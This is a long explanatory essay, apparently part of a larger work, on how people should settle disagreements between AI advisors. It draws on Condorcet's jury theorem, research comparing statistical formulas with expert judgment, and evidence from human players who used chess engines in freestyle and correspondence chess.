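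Professional fact checkers may have a skill at judging sources that carries over from one subject to another. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, asked 10 fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students to compare articles about bullying from two medical bodies. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members, while the American College of Pediatricians is a group of a few hundred that split off over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Many historians thought both were reliable, and most students preferred the College.

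The historians evaluate sources for a living, but they tended to stay on each website and study it. The fact checkers quickly left to find out what others said about the organisation, one of them after eight seconds. The study was small, and it scored how well people judged sources, not whether they could tell which answer was true. Looking up an AI company's reputation would also do little to show whether its system was right about a particular scan. But the fact checkers did better without being specialists in child health, using a habit that other people could learn.

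That suggests the last prediction, that training can raise split accuracy without raising solo accuracy. Such training would probably have to tell people when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found tentative signs that people and AI did better together when people learned the outcomes of their decisions. Explanations from the AI were associated with better joint results when people got this feedback and worse results when they didn't. Most experiments give people little chance to learn this way, so they could miss an arbitration skill that takes practice to develop.

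## The case for a fixed combining rule

The first two positions differ on who should settle a split. The third is that nobody should settle individual splits, and that people should instead choose a combining rule before the cases arrive and let its answers stand, even when they look wrong. A hospital might have three AI systems read every scan and put the majority's reading in the report. Its doctors would still use their judgment to pick the systems and the rule, but they would change the rule only after checking its results over many cases.

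Besides Condorcet's theorem about voting, this position draws on almost a century of research comparing people's judgment with simple formulas.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the theorem in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is right. Suppose that *n* voters, an odd number, each choose the right answer with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is

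C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above half of *n* gives the probability that the majority is right. If *p* is more than one half, the total rises as the panel grows and approaches certainty. If *p* is less than one half, it falls toward zero.

| Accuracy of each voter | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
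|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

The voters don't have to be equally accurate. In a large enough panel of independent voters, an average accuracy above one half will do. In a small panel, the mix matters too. *More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on jury theorems, describes a 1956 result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding about which mix is best for a given average. Five voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority in 68% of cases. Three who are always right and two who are always wrong have the same average, and their majority never errs. (Anyone who knew which three they were could skip the vote and ask one of them.)

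A more serious limit is that advisors must be better than chance on the particular question, not just on average. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisors with an average accuracy of 70%. If they are 70% accurate on every question, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they are 89% accurate on half the questions and 51% accurate on the other half, the majority is right only 76% of the time, because voting barely helps on the hard half.

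When a question misleads most advisors, as the injured pelvis did, consulting more advisors like them makes the wrong answer more likely to win. An overseer can't detect this from the vote count, because advisors who are each right 20% of the time split in the same proportions as advisors who are each right 80% of the time. Shared errors also usually reduce the benefit of voting, although mathematicians have proved versions of the theorem for voters who aren't independent.

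### Formulas against experts

Condorcet's theorem gives the accuracy of a majority, but it can't show whether a person who can overrule the majority would do better. The main evidence on that comes from psychology. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning information about someone into a prediction. Grove and Meehl later described one as a formal method, such as an equation or an actuarial table, and the other as a conclusion that a clinician reaches "in the head".

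An early comparison of expert judgment with a formal method was a 1928 study of 3,000 people paroled in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each person by counting how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1996 Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies of this kind, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to success at school. The formal method was clearly more accurate than the experts in 64, about as accurate in another 64, and less accurate in eight.

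Many of these formulas multiply each piece of information by a weight and add the results. Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, showed in 1979 that even formulas that gave every piece of information equal weight tended to beat experts. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it. One reason formulas do better is that they always give the same answer to the same inputs, while a person's answer can depend on tiredness or on the previous case. A majority vote is an equal-weight formula whose inputs are the advisors' answers.

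The philosophers Bishop and Trout turned these findings into a "Golden Rule" that prediction rules match or beat experts who have the same evidence. An arbiter often has more evidence than the rule does. A radiologist, for example, can look at the scan as well as the votes. But the rule can include her opinion, because the research concerns how to combine information, whatever its source. She could read the scan before seeing the AI systems' answers, and the hospital could count her reading as one vote, or as two if her record justified it. Supporters of a fixed rule object only to letting her decide afterwards how much her reading should count.

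Many clinicians of Meehl's time rejected the whole approach. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. A surgeon could say the same about a majority of advisors that is right in 80% of splits, because in this patient's case it is either right or wrong. Meehl and Dawes replied that someone who had to play Russian roulette once would want the revolver with one bullet rather than the one with five. Frequencies are likewise the surgeon's best guide to a single patient, unless the surgeon knows something that sets that patient apart.

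### Averaging numbers

When advisors give numbers, there is a further argument for a rule, because an average can be closer to the truth than any of the answers that went into it. Imagine two forecasters whose predictions are always off by 10 and 12 units respectively. In two cases out of three, both miss in the same direction, and the average of their predictions is off by 11. In the third case, one is too high and the other too low, so most of the error cancels and the average is off by only 1. The mean error of the average is therefore

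(11 + 11 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 7.67

An arbiter who picked the better of the two forecasts every time would be off by 10. If arbitration means choosing one forecast, even perfect arbitration is less accurate here than averaging the two.

Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, who study how people use advice, generalised this comparison in their 2009 PAR model. The letters stand for probability, accuracy and redundancy. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, explain the three quantities as follows:

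- *Probability* is the chance that the arbiter correctly identifies which of two sources is more accurate overall.
- *Accuracy* is the ratio of the worse source's mean error to the better one's, which is 1.2 for the two forecasters.
- *Redundancy* is how similar the two sources' errors are. The model measures it by the *bracketing rate*, the share of cases in which the truth lies between the two estimates. More bracketing means less redundancy.

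Choosing one source beats averaging only if the arbiter is likely to identify the better source, that source is clearly better, and the two seldom bracket the truth. With the two forecasters, if *b* is the bracketing rate and *P* is the probability of identifying the better one, the mean errors are

averaging: 11 − 10*b*

choosing: 10*P* + 12(1 − *P*)

An arbiter who always identifies the better forecaster does worse than averaging the forecasts once the bracketing rate exceeds 10%. For an arbiter who is right three times out of four, the threshold is 5%. An arbiter who guesses does worse if there is any bracketing.

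Real errors vary in size, which makes averaging less effective than in this example. Suppose one source's errors are 30% larger than the other's. If each source's errors were constant in size, averaging would match an arbiter who always backs the better source when the two forecasts bracket the truth 15% of the time. On the curves that Herzog and Hertwig plot for realistic errors, the break-even rate is about 35%. The model also assumes that the arbiter backs the same source throughout. When errors vary, an arbiter who could tell which forecast was closer in each case might beat the average.

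Herzog and Hertwig found little sign that people can do better than averaging their own conflicting guesses. They asked 285 students to answer 20 general knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's adults can read, and then to answer them again. The students then saw both of their answers and gave a final one. On the questions where they picked one of their earlier answers or started afresh, only 42% of students were more accurate than they would have been by averaging. Choosing between two outside advisors might be easier, since their answers can reflect different knowledge.

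People may neglect averaging because they misunderstand it. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll found that people commonly believe the average of two judges' estimates is no more accurate than the average judge. Someone with that belief would expect the two forecasters' average to be off by 11, but it is off by 7.67.

Yes-or-no questions offer no such gain. If one advisor says a bone is broken and the other says it isn't, there is no middle answer where their errors could cancel. That is why settling splits by coin toss left the two 80% accurate advisors at 80% overall. In numerical estimation, the second opinion can be the most valuable one. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a classroom exercise in which Soll asks students to guess the value of the nickels that would fit in a large water bottle. A single guess is off by $45 on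 average, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30.

A fixed rule is therefore least useful when two equally good advisors disagree on a yes-or-no question. Without a third advisor or a difference in track record, it does no better than a coin flip.

### Why a sound vote can look doubtful

Adding advisors makes a majority more reliable, but Sasahara and colleagues show that it also makes the panel look more divided. They define *visible dissent* as a vote with at least two advisors on each side, whereas a split takes only one dissenter. They chose the stricter condition partly because a single advisor's mistake can't explain such a vote.

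Their most striking example has 20 independent advisors who are each right 90% of the time. All 20 are right in 12% of cases (0.9^20), and exactly one is wrong in 27% (20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19). The chance that 19 or 20 are wrong is negligible, so in the remaining 61% of cases there are at least two advisors on each side. Yet the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. A person overseeing this panel would see two or more advisors dissent in about three cases out of five, but would almost never have good reason to act on it.

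As a panel grows, visible dissent and a correct majority both approach certainty, and the advisors' accuracy, *p*, determines which does so faster. In a large panel, each extra advisor multiplies the chance of avoiding visible dissent by roughly *p*, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)). These factors are equal when *p* is 4/5. If accuracy is at least 80%, a correct majority is more likely than visible dissent in a panel of any size. At lower accuracies, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely, first doing so with 14 advisors if each is 70% accurate and with 6 if each is 60% accurate.

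| Accuracy of each advisor | Number of advisors | Majority right | Visible dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | over 99.999% | 61% |
| 80% | 20 | 99.8% | 93% |
| 70% | 14 | 94% | 95% |
| 60% | 6 | 68% | 73% |

Past the boundary, a divided panel can still be more likely right than wrong. The 14 advisors in the third row are divided with a correct majority in 89% of all cases. When they visibly disagree, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

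An arbiter who treats visible dissent as a sign of trouble will therefore be tempted to intervene mostly where the vote is sound. Sasahara and colleagues did not test whether people react this way, but other research suggests that some do. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task, disagreement among three advisors made participants less willing to accept advice, whether it was good or bad. The Fuqua School of Business reports an experiment by Soll, Larrick and Bruce Mei in which participants imagined owning a retail company and relying on four consultants to predict its value. Participants who saw only the consultants' backgrounds preferred a varied group. Those who saw only the predictions put more trust in consultants who gave similar answers, even though varied groups disagree more and their errors are more likely to cancel out.

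The size of the majority does matter, though. If advisors are independent and equally accurate, and the winning side leads by *d* votes, the probability that it is right is

1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*d*]

If 14 advisors are each right 70% of the time, a 10–4 vote is right 99.4% of the time and an 8–6 vote 84.5%, compared with 94% across all votes. It is therefore sensible for an arbiter to have less confidence in an 8–6 vote, but that is a weak reason to side with the minority. By the earlier rule about overruling, an arbiter relying only on their own independent reading should overrule an 8–6 vote only if that reading is more than 84.5% accurate, well above the advisors' 70%. A hospital could also build the margin into its rule, for example by accepting lopsided votes and ordering another test after narrow ones.

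### The broken leg

The main objection to never overriding a rule comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula uses age, field and personality to predict a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would now override the formula. It has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected it, but a person can see at once that the broken leg outweighs everything else.

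The same thing can happen with AI advisors. Thirteen might approve a combination of drugs while the fourteenth points out that the patient is allergic to one of the ingredients. A vote would count that warning as one opinion among 14. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping a minority's warning of a serious risk visible even when a system presents a single combined answer. Someone then has to decide whether the warning is right.

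Meehl accepted that people should overrule a formula in cases like the broken leg, but thought such cases were rare. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can confirm, and it makes a trip to the cinema almost impossible. A doctor's feeling that a patient "doesn't look like" someone with the predicted illness is not a fact others can confirm, and it doesn't come close to ruling out the illness. Defenders of a fixed rule usually reply to the broken-leg objection that people who are allowed to make exceptions make far too many.

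Overruling the majority on hunches can quickly cancel the gains from overruling it for good reason. Suppose the advisors split on 100 cases and the majority is right in 80. In 5 of the other 20, there is a decisive fact that the vote doesn't reflect. An arbiter who overrules only those five raises the score from 80 to 85. If the arbiter also overrules 15 of the remaining cases on hunches no better than chance, about 13 of those decisions will replace a right answer with a wrong one and about 2 will do the reverse. The score then falls to roughly 75, which is lower than if the arbiter had always followed the majority. Seven or eight such hunches are enough to cancel the benefit of finding all five decisive facts.

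A 1984 study by Leli and Filskov found a similar pattern among clinicians looking for signs of brain damage in patients' test results. A statistical rule was right 83% of the time. Experienced clinicians were right 58% of the time from the test results alone, and 75% when they could also see the rule's answer. Inexperienced clinicians went from 63% to 68%. The rule helped both groups, but both would have been right more often if they had followed it every time.

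The clinicians were much less accurate alone than the rule was, so by the earlier calculation they should seldom have overruled it. That result doesn't show that an arbiter who is more accurate than each of the advisors should follow a fixed rule. Supporters of a fixed rule can write some exceptions into it in advance. A hospital could discard the vote of any system that reports a missing scan, or send every allergy warning to a pharmacist. This works only for exceptions that people anticipate, and nobody would have anticipated the professor's broken leg.

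If the argument for a fixed rule is right, people who can overrule a vote or an average should usually do worse than the rule alone on the same cases, and those who overrule it most often should tend to do worst. An arbiter who beat the rule when the advisors disagreed, over enough cases to exclude luck, would be evidence against that argument.

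## Evidence from chess players who consulted engines

Chess players have used AI advisors in competition since the late 1990s, and most of them also have a long record of games played without one, so chess is a good place to test whether knowing a subject makes someone better at using advice about it. If it does, the players who are strongest on their own should also get the best results with *engines*, the programs that analyse a position and recommend a move.

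A player's rating is the nearest thing chess has to solo accuracy. In the widely used Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ [1 + 10^(−*d*/400)]

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half. A 200-point advantage is worth 0.76 points per game. Many club players have ratings between 1,000 and 2,000, while grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title, are usually around 2,500 or above.

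Split accuracy, meaning how often a player chose the better move when engines disagreed, is harder to find because tournaments don't record it. They record who won, but a player can also win with engines by preparing better openings or buying a faster computer, so winning doesn't prove skill at arbitration.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

In *freestyle chess*, players may use any help they like during a game. A person who plays with an engine's advice is called a *centaur*. The best-known freestyle tournament is the first of the eight PAL/CSS events, held online in 2005, which Kasparov used as his example of process beating strength. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it under the name ZackS. Their US ratings were 1685 and, by their own report, 1381. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1685 could expect to score about one point in 100 games against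 a grandmaster rated 2500. In the final they faced grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and a colleague rated above 2600. They won 2.5–1.5, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They relied mainly on two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, running on ordinary computers. In each position they listed candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their experience of similar positions or on what the engines agreed on. Each player then explored different lines. When one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' analyses.

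They listed "extensive knowledge of each chess engine used" among their main strengths, including how each one evaluated certain types of position. This is the kind of failure map that the administrator with three database queries could have built. They also thought they could overcome the *horizon effect*, in which an engine can miss a danger that lies just beyond the number of moves it searches ahead. A person can get around this by playing a line forward on the board and asking the engine to search again from there.

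However, much of their success came from preparation. Three of the four games in the final were draws, so the one ZackS won decided the match. Stephen had tried out ideas in that opening in hundreds of earlier games on the chess server. The pair chose their move order because they expected Dobrov, who seldom played this defence, to respond with the line they had studied most. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game several months before. Opening books listed the position as satisfactory for Black, but that was based on White's usual move, a bishop retreat. Dobrov was already using up his time while ZackS were still playing prepared moves.

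Much of that is plainly chess knowledge, and none of it is arbitration. The clearest case of arbitration came on move 23, when nearly all the engines ranked pushing a pawn to h3 first. The amateurs moved their queen to e3 instead, reasoning that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They pushed the h-pawn a move later. Only someone who understood chess could have given that reason for overruling the engines.

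Their method could also fail, even in a match they won against a player called Rentner2. In one game, they couldn't reach a clear conclusion about a complicated position, chose a move they later marked as a mistake, and were soon "probably even lost". In the next game, they had the advantage, argued about how to continue, and missed the best move.

Cramton and Stephen were weak players by a grandmaster's standards, but they weren't novices. They had studied their openings deeply and believed they could play better than their ratings suggested. Their victory shows that engines can make up for an enormous difference in chess skill. It is much weaker evidence that the amateurs judged the engines' advice better than the grandmasters did.

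### Later freestyle tournaments

Seven more tournaments make it possible to check whether the first result was a fluke. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in some of them, covered several for ChessBase. He found that in the third, in 2006, few of the highest-rated players beat the specialists in computer-assisted chess.

The main stage of the sixth event, in June 2007, had 112 participants. Nickel (2007) reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that first place went to an engine playing on its own, a copy of the program Rybka running on 32 processors and entered as "Mission Control". About half of the participants let their engines play automatically, as did five of the ten who qualified for the final. None of the grandmasters qualified. ZackS came 54th, with four points from eight games.

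Mission Control's operator followed one advisor without exception and finished ahead of more than a hundred others, but few of those opponents had comparable hardware, so the result gives only limited support for a fixed rule. Three weeks later, Mission Control came sixth of ten in the final (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). The winning team's leader, Vasik Rajlich, knew both chess and the advisor exceptionally well. He was an international master (the title below grandmaster) and had written the engine Rybka.

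Nickel described the next three finishers as centaurs too, but one of them, an international master playing as "Klosterfrau", took an active part in only two of his nine games. He left the rest to his engine and a strong *opening book* (a stored collection of opening moves). He finished half a point behind Rajlich.

Mission Control's defeat in the first round shows what a person could still add. Its opponent was Nick Carlin, an English IT expert who played as "Flyingfatman". Carlin steered the game into a fashionable opening and then played a fairly new move that wasn't in the engine's opening book. The engine kept moving quickly when it needed to search for longer. On move 24, after a short analysis with his own engine, Carlin moved a bishop to prepare an attack that depended on a sacrifice six moves later. Mission Control's search didn't reach the sacrifice until the position was already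 lost.

Nickel's report also includes a rating list based only on freestyle games. ZackS was rated 2616 after 65 games, 33rd of the 118 players listed. All six grandmasters who played in the main stage of the sixth event are on the list, and only one was rated higher than ZackS, at 2657. Three were between 2560 and 2576, and the other two were at 2318 and 2233. Most of the grandmasters had played fewer than 30 games, so gaps of 50 points could easily be luck, and some may have had slower computers. Even so, when using engines, the grandmasters had little or no advantage over Cramton and Stephen, whom they would have beaten almost every time without them.

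Cramton reached another final in April 2008, this time as "Luminarydebris". ChessBase reported that more than 90 players and teams entered the eighth event, including 26 titled players. Cramton placed eighth of the ten qualifiers, though two players with the same score were eliminated on tiebreak. A second final makes it less likely that the 2005 win was pure luck.

### Did the people improve on the engines?

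A freestyle player who always copied an engine's moves would play exactly as well as the engine. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan tested whether freestyle players did better than that. He used Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine, to analyse games from all eight PAL/CSS events and from matches between engines. The main comparison covered 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers alone, all from 2005 to 2008.

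Regan measured how often players chose Stockfish's preferred move (*move matching*) and how much worse their moves were than the preferred ones, by Stockfish's evaluation (*average error*). Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places for move matching, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for average error.

These results can both be true because a move that differs from Stockfish's choice may be much worse or almost as good. Suppose a centaur matches Stockfish on 60 moves out of 100 and loses 0.1 pawns on each of the other 40. Its average error is 0.04 pawns per move. An engine that matches on only 50 moves but loses 0.06 pawns on each of the rest has an average error of 0.03, so it plays more accurately overall even though it finds the best move less often.

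Average error is probably the better guide to playing strength, so Regan's results don't show that people made engines much stronger. The comparison may be a little unfair to the people, though, because the engines with the lowest errors had two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. Regan had also worried that an earlier version of the study favoured freestyle teams, because it analysed the games with a version of Rybka, which many of the teams had used too. Switching to Stockfish reduced that problem.

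Regan didn't separate the teams by how strong their human members were at chess. To find out whether stronger players made better centaurs, researchers had to compare how the same people performed in different kinds of chess.

### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, studied 112 players. They identified members of FIDE, the international chess federation, who had played in the official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017, then looked up the same players' conventional games from 2000 onwards. In engine chess, the person chooses and adjusts the engine beforehand, but the engine plays the game.

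| | Conventional chess | Centaur chess | Engine chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Games ending in a draw | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Effect of a higher rating on winning | Large | None found | None found |
| Effect of a higher rating on losing | Large | Small | None found |

In conventional chess, a rating one standard deviation higher (183 points) raised the chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur chess, a higher rating made no detectable difference to the chance of winning. It lowered the chance of losing by 0.01%, which Krakowski and colleagues call negligible, but their coefficients indicate that this is the effect of a single rating point. A 183-point difference would lower the chance of losing by about two percentage points, which is small but not negligible.

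Players' past results in centaur chess predicted their future results better than their ratings did. Players with earlier centaur results one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. In engine chess, a similar measure predicted fewer losses. Krakowski and colleagues conclude that using engines well is a new capability, unrelated to traditional chess skill.

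This is the strongest evidence from chess for a separate skill, but it has several weaknesses. Everyone in the sample was a FIDE member, and the average rating was slightly above 1,800, so the results can't show how someone who barely knows the rules would do. Chess knowledge might matter a great deal up to club level and very little after that.

The researchers also inferred the new capability from results in past centaur tournaments, so anything that helped a player do well would count towards it, including a faster computer, a private opening book or a clever friend. They controlled for team size and, in some analyses, the engine's rating, but not for every such advantage. They looked for an explanation of how people add value in engine chess and couldn't find one, possibly because players keep their settings secret. One clue is that people who had used more engines lost fewer centaur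 games. This may be because comparing engines teaches people where each one fails, or only because keen players try more engines.

The finding that centaur performance is unrelated to rating also needs care. When each player was compared with the same player at other times, people didn't get better at centaur chess as their ratings rose. Higher-rated people could still have been better at it all along. The comparison across players is better evidence against this, because rating didn't predict centaur wins there.

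Frequent draws make differences in any kind of skill harder to detect, which could explain part of the drop in the effect of ratings. Draws can't easily explain the whole drop, because past centaur results still predicted wins in the same games. The engine-chess results add little, because they come from 122 games, and only 74 of those had data on the engines' ratings.

Krakowski and colleagues also found background information on 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994. This suggests that technical knowledge helps, though it may help partly with setting up computers rather than with judging between answers.

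### An arbiter who does nothing else

Humans who team up with chess engines, known as centaurs, suggest moves, prepare openings and manage the clock as well as settling disagreements between engines. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) isolated arbitration by simulating the whole team. Maia, a program that had learned to imitate human players, and Leela, which had learned by playing against itself, each recommended a move. The team played the move if they agreed, and an arbiter chose between the two if they didn't. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish.

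One arbiter was a chess expert, a stronger version of Stockfish that evaluated the two recommended moves and chose the one it thought better. Another had received no chess instruction and had learned only from the results of games. It chose between Maia and Leela based on the position alone, without seeing what either recommended, so it could succeed only by knowing which of them tended to do better in which kind of position. The researchers also estimated what an arbiter could achieve with foresight, by playing out both moves to the end of the game before choosing.

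| Who settled the disagreements | Score per game |
|---|---|
| No one: Leela played alone | 0.35 |
| No one: Maia played alone | 0.40 |
| The expert, looking one move deep | 0.48 |
| The expert at its best setting | 0.50 |
| The arbiter trained only on results | 0.54 |
| The arbiter with foresight | 0.80 |

The expert improved the team, but making it a much stronger chess player hardly helped. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.94 against the same opponent by choosing its own moves, but as an arbiter it never scored above about 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it suffered from a "curse of knowledge". It chose moves that would have been best if it were playing the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela would be suggesting the later moves.

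This explanation limits how far the result applies. Shoresh and Loewenstein point out that when a decision stands alone, an expert who judges the options on their merits is the best possible arbiter. A radiologist deciding whether a bone is broken, for example, doesn't need to consider who will read the next scan. The result is more relevant to long projects, where an expert might approve a brilliant plan that the AI systems can't carry out.

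The arbiter that learned from results also had an advantage that people lack. During its training, the researchers took each disagreement and played the game on from both recommended moves, so it learned what would have happened either way, whereas a surgeon never finds out how the other operation would have gone. The arbiter also had some chess knowledge. Its network gave more weight to occupied squares than to empty ones, and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that an arbiter needs some domain knowledge, but not more than the advisors have.

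What the model learned was too complex to write down as a short set of rules. When the researchers trained a simpler model that could only add up weighted features, such as the number of pieces and legal moves, it chose the same advisor every time.

The researchers then made Leela stronger, with a stronger opponent to match, and left Maia unchanged. With a moderate gap between the advisors, both arbiters still did better than Leela alone, and the expert now did better than the arbiter trained on results. With larger gaps, neither did better than Leela alone. The arbiter with foresight still gained a lot, so Maia was still right on rare occasions when it mattered, but neither of the realistic arbiters could identify them. When one advisor is far better than the other, it may be sensible to always follow the better one, even though a perfect arbiter would not.

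### Correspondence chess

The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use engines, and its standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves. If an expert with plenty of time can improve on an engine's advice, the improvement should show in correspondence chess.

Leonardo Ljubicic, the 28th world correspondence champion, was a good but not elite player without engines. He put his FIDE rating at about 2200, far below grandmaster level, in an interview with Fischer (2016), *Better than an engine*. His correspondence rating was 2604 when he won a key game in the final, but the two ratings can't be compared directly because they come from different groups of players. His case agrees with the finding that exceptional unaided skill isn't necessary.

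Ljubicic, a world champion, preferred not to arbitrate between engines. He advised players to stick mainly to one and learn its strengths and weaknesses, because otherwise they would keep having to choose between two or three recommended moves without understanding how they differed. In his case, a 2200-rated player would have been judging the moves of several engines rated above 3300, which is an example of Goldman's novice problem.

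Knowing one engine well helped Ljubicic tell when it was wrong. In the game from the final, his engines suggested a rook move, but he noticed that their evaluation of White's position didn't improve as they searched deeper. He took this as a sign that the position needed a different approach, and brought his king into play instead. Someone with little chess knowledge could notice that an evaluation had stopped improving, but finding the king move took more chess knowledge. Ljubicic said that guiding an engine well depends on general chess knowledge, such as an understanding of pawn structures.

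Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd title in 2022, makes a stronger claim for human judgment. He argues in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) that engines are weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place, and that a person can supply the plan and use the engine to check it.

A 2017 game supports Edwards's view. Playing White against the reigning Russian correspondence champion, he chose a bishop move on move 12 that engines rated poorly, even after days of analysis, because it seemed to lose a piece. He then played the line forward to a bishop sacrifice four moves later and ran the engine from there. This took the search past its earlier horizon, and the engine confirmed that White was winning. Edwards recognised the idea partly because he had written a book about that sacrifice, so his domain expertise helped him choose which line to check.

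Edwards's best example from the world final is less convincing. Against Sergey Osipov, he spent 119 moves trying to force open a locked position. He planned to make Black advance one pawn, which he thought would give him a winning attack. On move after move, engines that ran for five days or longer rated more than a dozen moves equally. Edwards took this to mean that they couldn't detect the plan. But engines would also rate a dozen moves equally if all of them led to a draw, and the game was drawn.

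Edwards's title also doesn't show that his planning beat anyone. He tied with three other players and took first place on a tiebreak, having drawn 14 of his 16 games. He acknowledges in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. The other was against a player who dropped out of the tournament and lost 13 of 16 games. Edwards also writes in the paper that his earlier successes came before engines based on neural networks, and that these engines have since changed everything.

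The results of world championship finals show how little room is left.

| Final | Year it began | Champion's wins minus losses | How the title was decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965 | 12 | Hans Berliner won by three points |
| 28th | 2013 | 4 | Ljubicic finished clear first |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2 | Edwards won a four-way tiebreak |
| 33rd | 2022 | 1 | Ten players shared the title |

The 33rd final ended in August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) states that 126 of the final's 136 games were draws, and that the other ten were wins awarded because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, had died. The ten players who received those wins became joint world champions. The other six had drawn every game, including the one against Dronov, and missed the title by half a point.

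The organisers couldn't find 17 qualified players for the 34th final and started it with 15. By 23 August 2026, 54% of the games had finished. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* for 2026 notes that they ended "unfortunately all in draws".

### When the advisors are nearly perfect

Arbitration matters less as advisors improve. With the three independent advisors from the earlier example, each right 80% of the time, a perfect arbiter would correct nearly one majority decision in ten. If each is right 99% of the time, they disagree in only 3% of cases, and a perfect arbiter would correct about three decisions in 10,000. By the rule about overruling, a person relying only on their own independent answer should then overrule the majority only if they are right more than 99% of the time, and no chess player is that accurate when judged against a modern engine.

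Chess engines also often disagree when the choice doesn't affect the result. In a drawn position, one engine may prefer a rook move and another a king move when both keep the draw, so the arbiter can choose either. In the pelvis case, by contrast, the choice of operation mattered a great deal to the patient. An arbiter can therefore save time by first checking whether the rival answers would lead to different outcomes.

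The player's remaining work mostly comes before or after the engines' advice. Edwards recommends choosing openings that lead to slow, closed positions, where engines may still be less reliable, and avoiding long forced sequences that an opponent's engine can easily handle. He also thinks computing power matters, and mainly blames Russia's poor result in a recent team event on sanctions that cut its players off from powerful hardware. The player also has to enter the right move, as the clerical error in the 32nd final showed.

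Few AI advisors outside chess are close to this level. The systems that recommended the wrong operation on the injured pelvis also got many other cases wrong, so a surgeon who consulted them would be more like a freestyle player in 2005 than a correspondence player today. In 2005, engines were already far stronger than Cramton and Stephen, but they still had weaknesses that a well-prepared amateur could learn to recognise.

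## Does skill at a task predict skill at judging AI advice on it?

Chess tournaments couldn't show whether strong players were better judges of their engines' suggestions, because results also depended on preparation and hardware. Experiments on AI advice can come closer to showing this, because they compare people's answers with and without an AI on cases with known answers.

People who are good at a task usually do better than others when an AI helps them, but this may be because they already knew more of the answers. Judging advice well means accepting it more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and someone can be good at a task without being good at this.

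### A tie-breaker who hasn't seen the AI's answer

Usually an AI makes a recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this with a procedure in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. One person and the AI assess a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person assesses the case without seeing the AI's answer and breaks the tie. For example, if a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and the AI thinks it is cancerous, a second dermatologist's independent opinion decides the diagnosis.

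The comparison used 10 datasets from earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. In some, doctors diagnosed skin cancer or growths in the colon. In others, mostly laypeople tried to spot deepfake videos, false headlines or fake hotel reviews, or to predict whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the tie-breaking by taking answers that people had given without AI help and working out what every possible pair of people would have decided together with the AI.

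The tie-break procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was 4.45 points.

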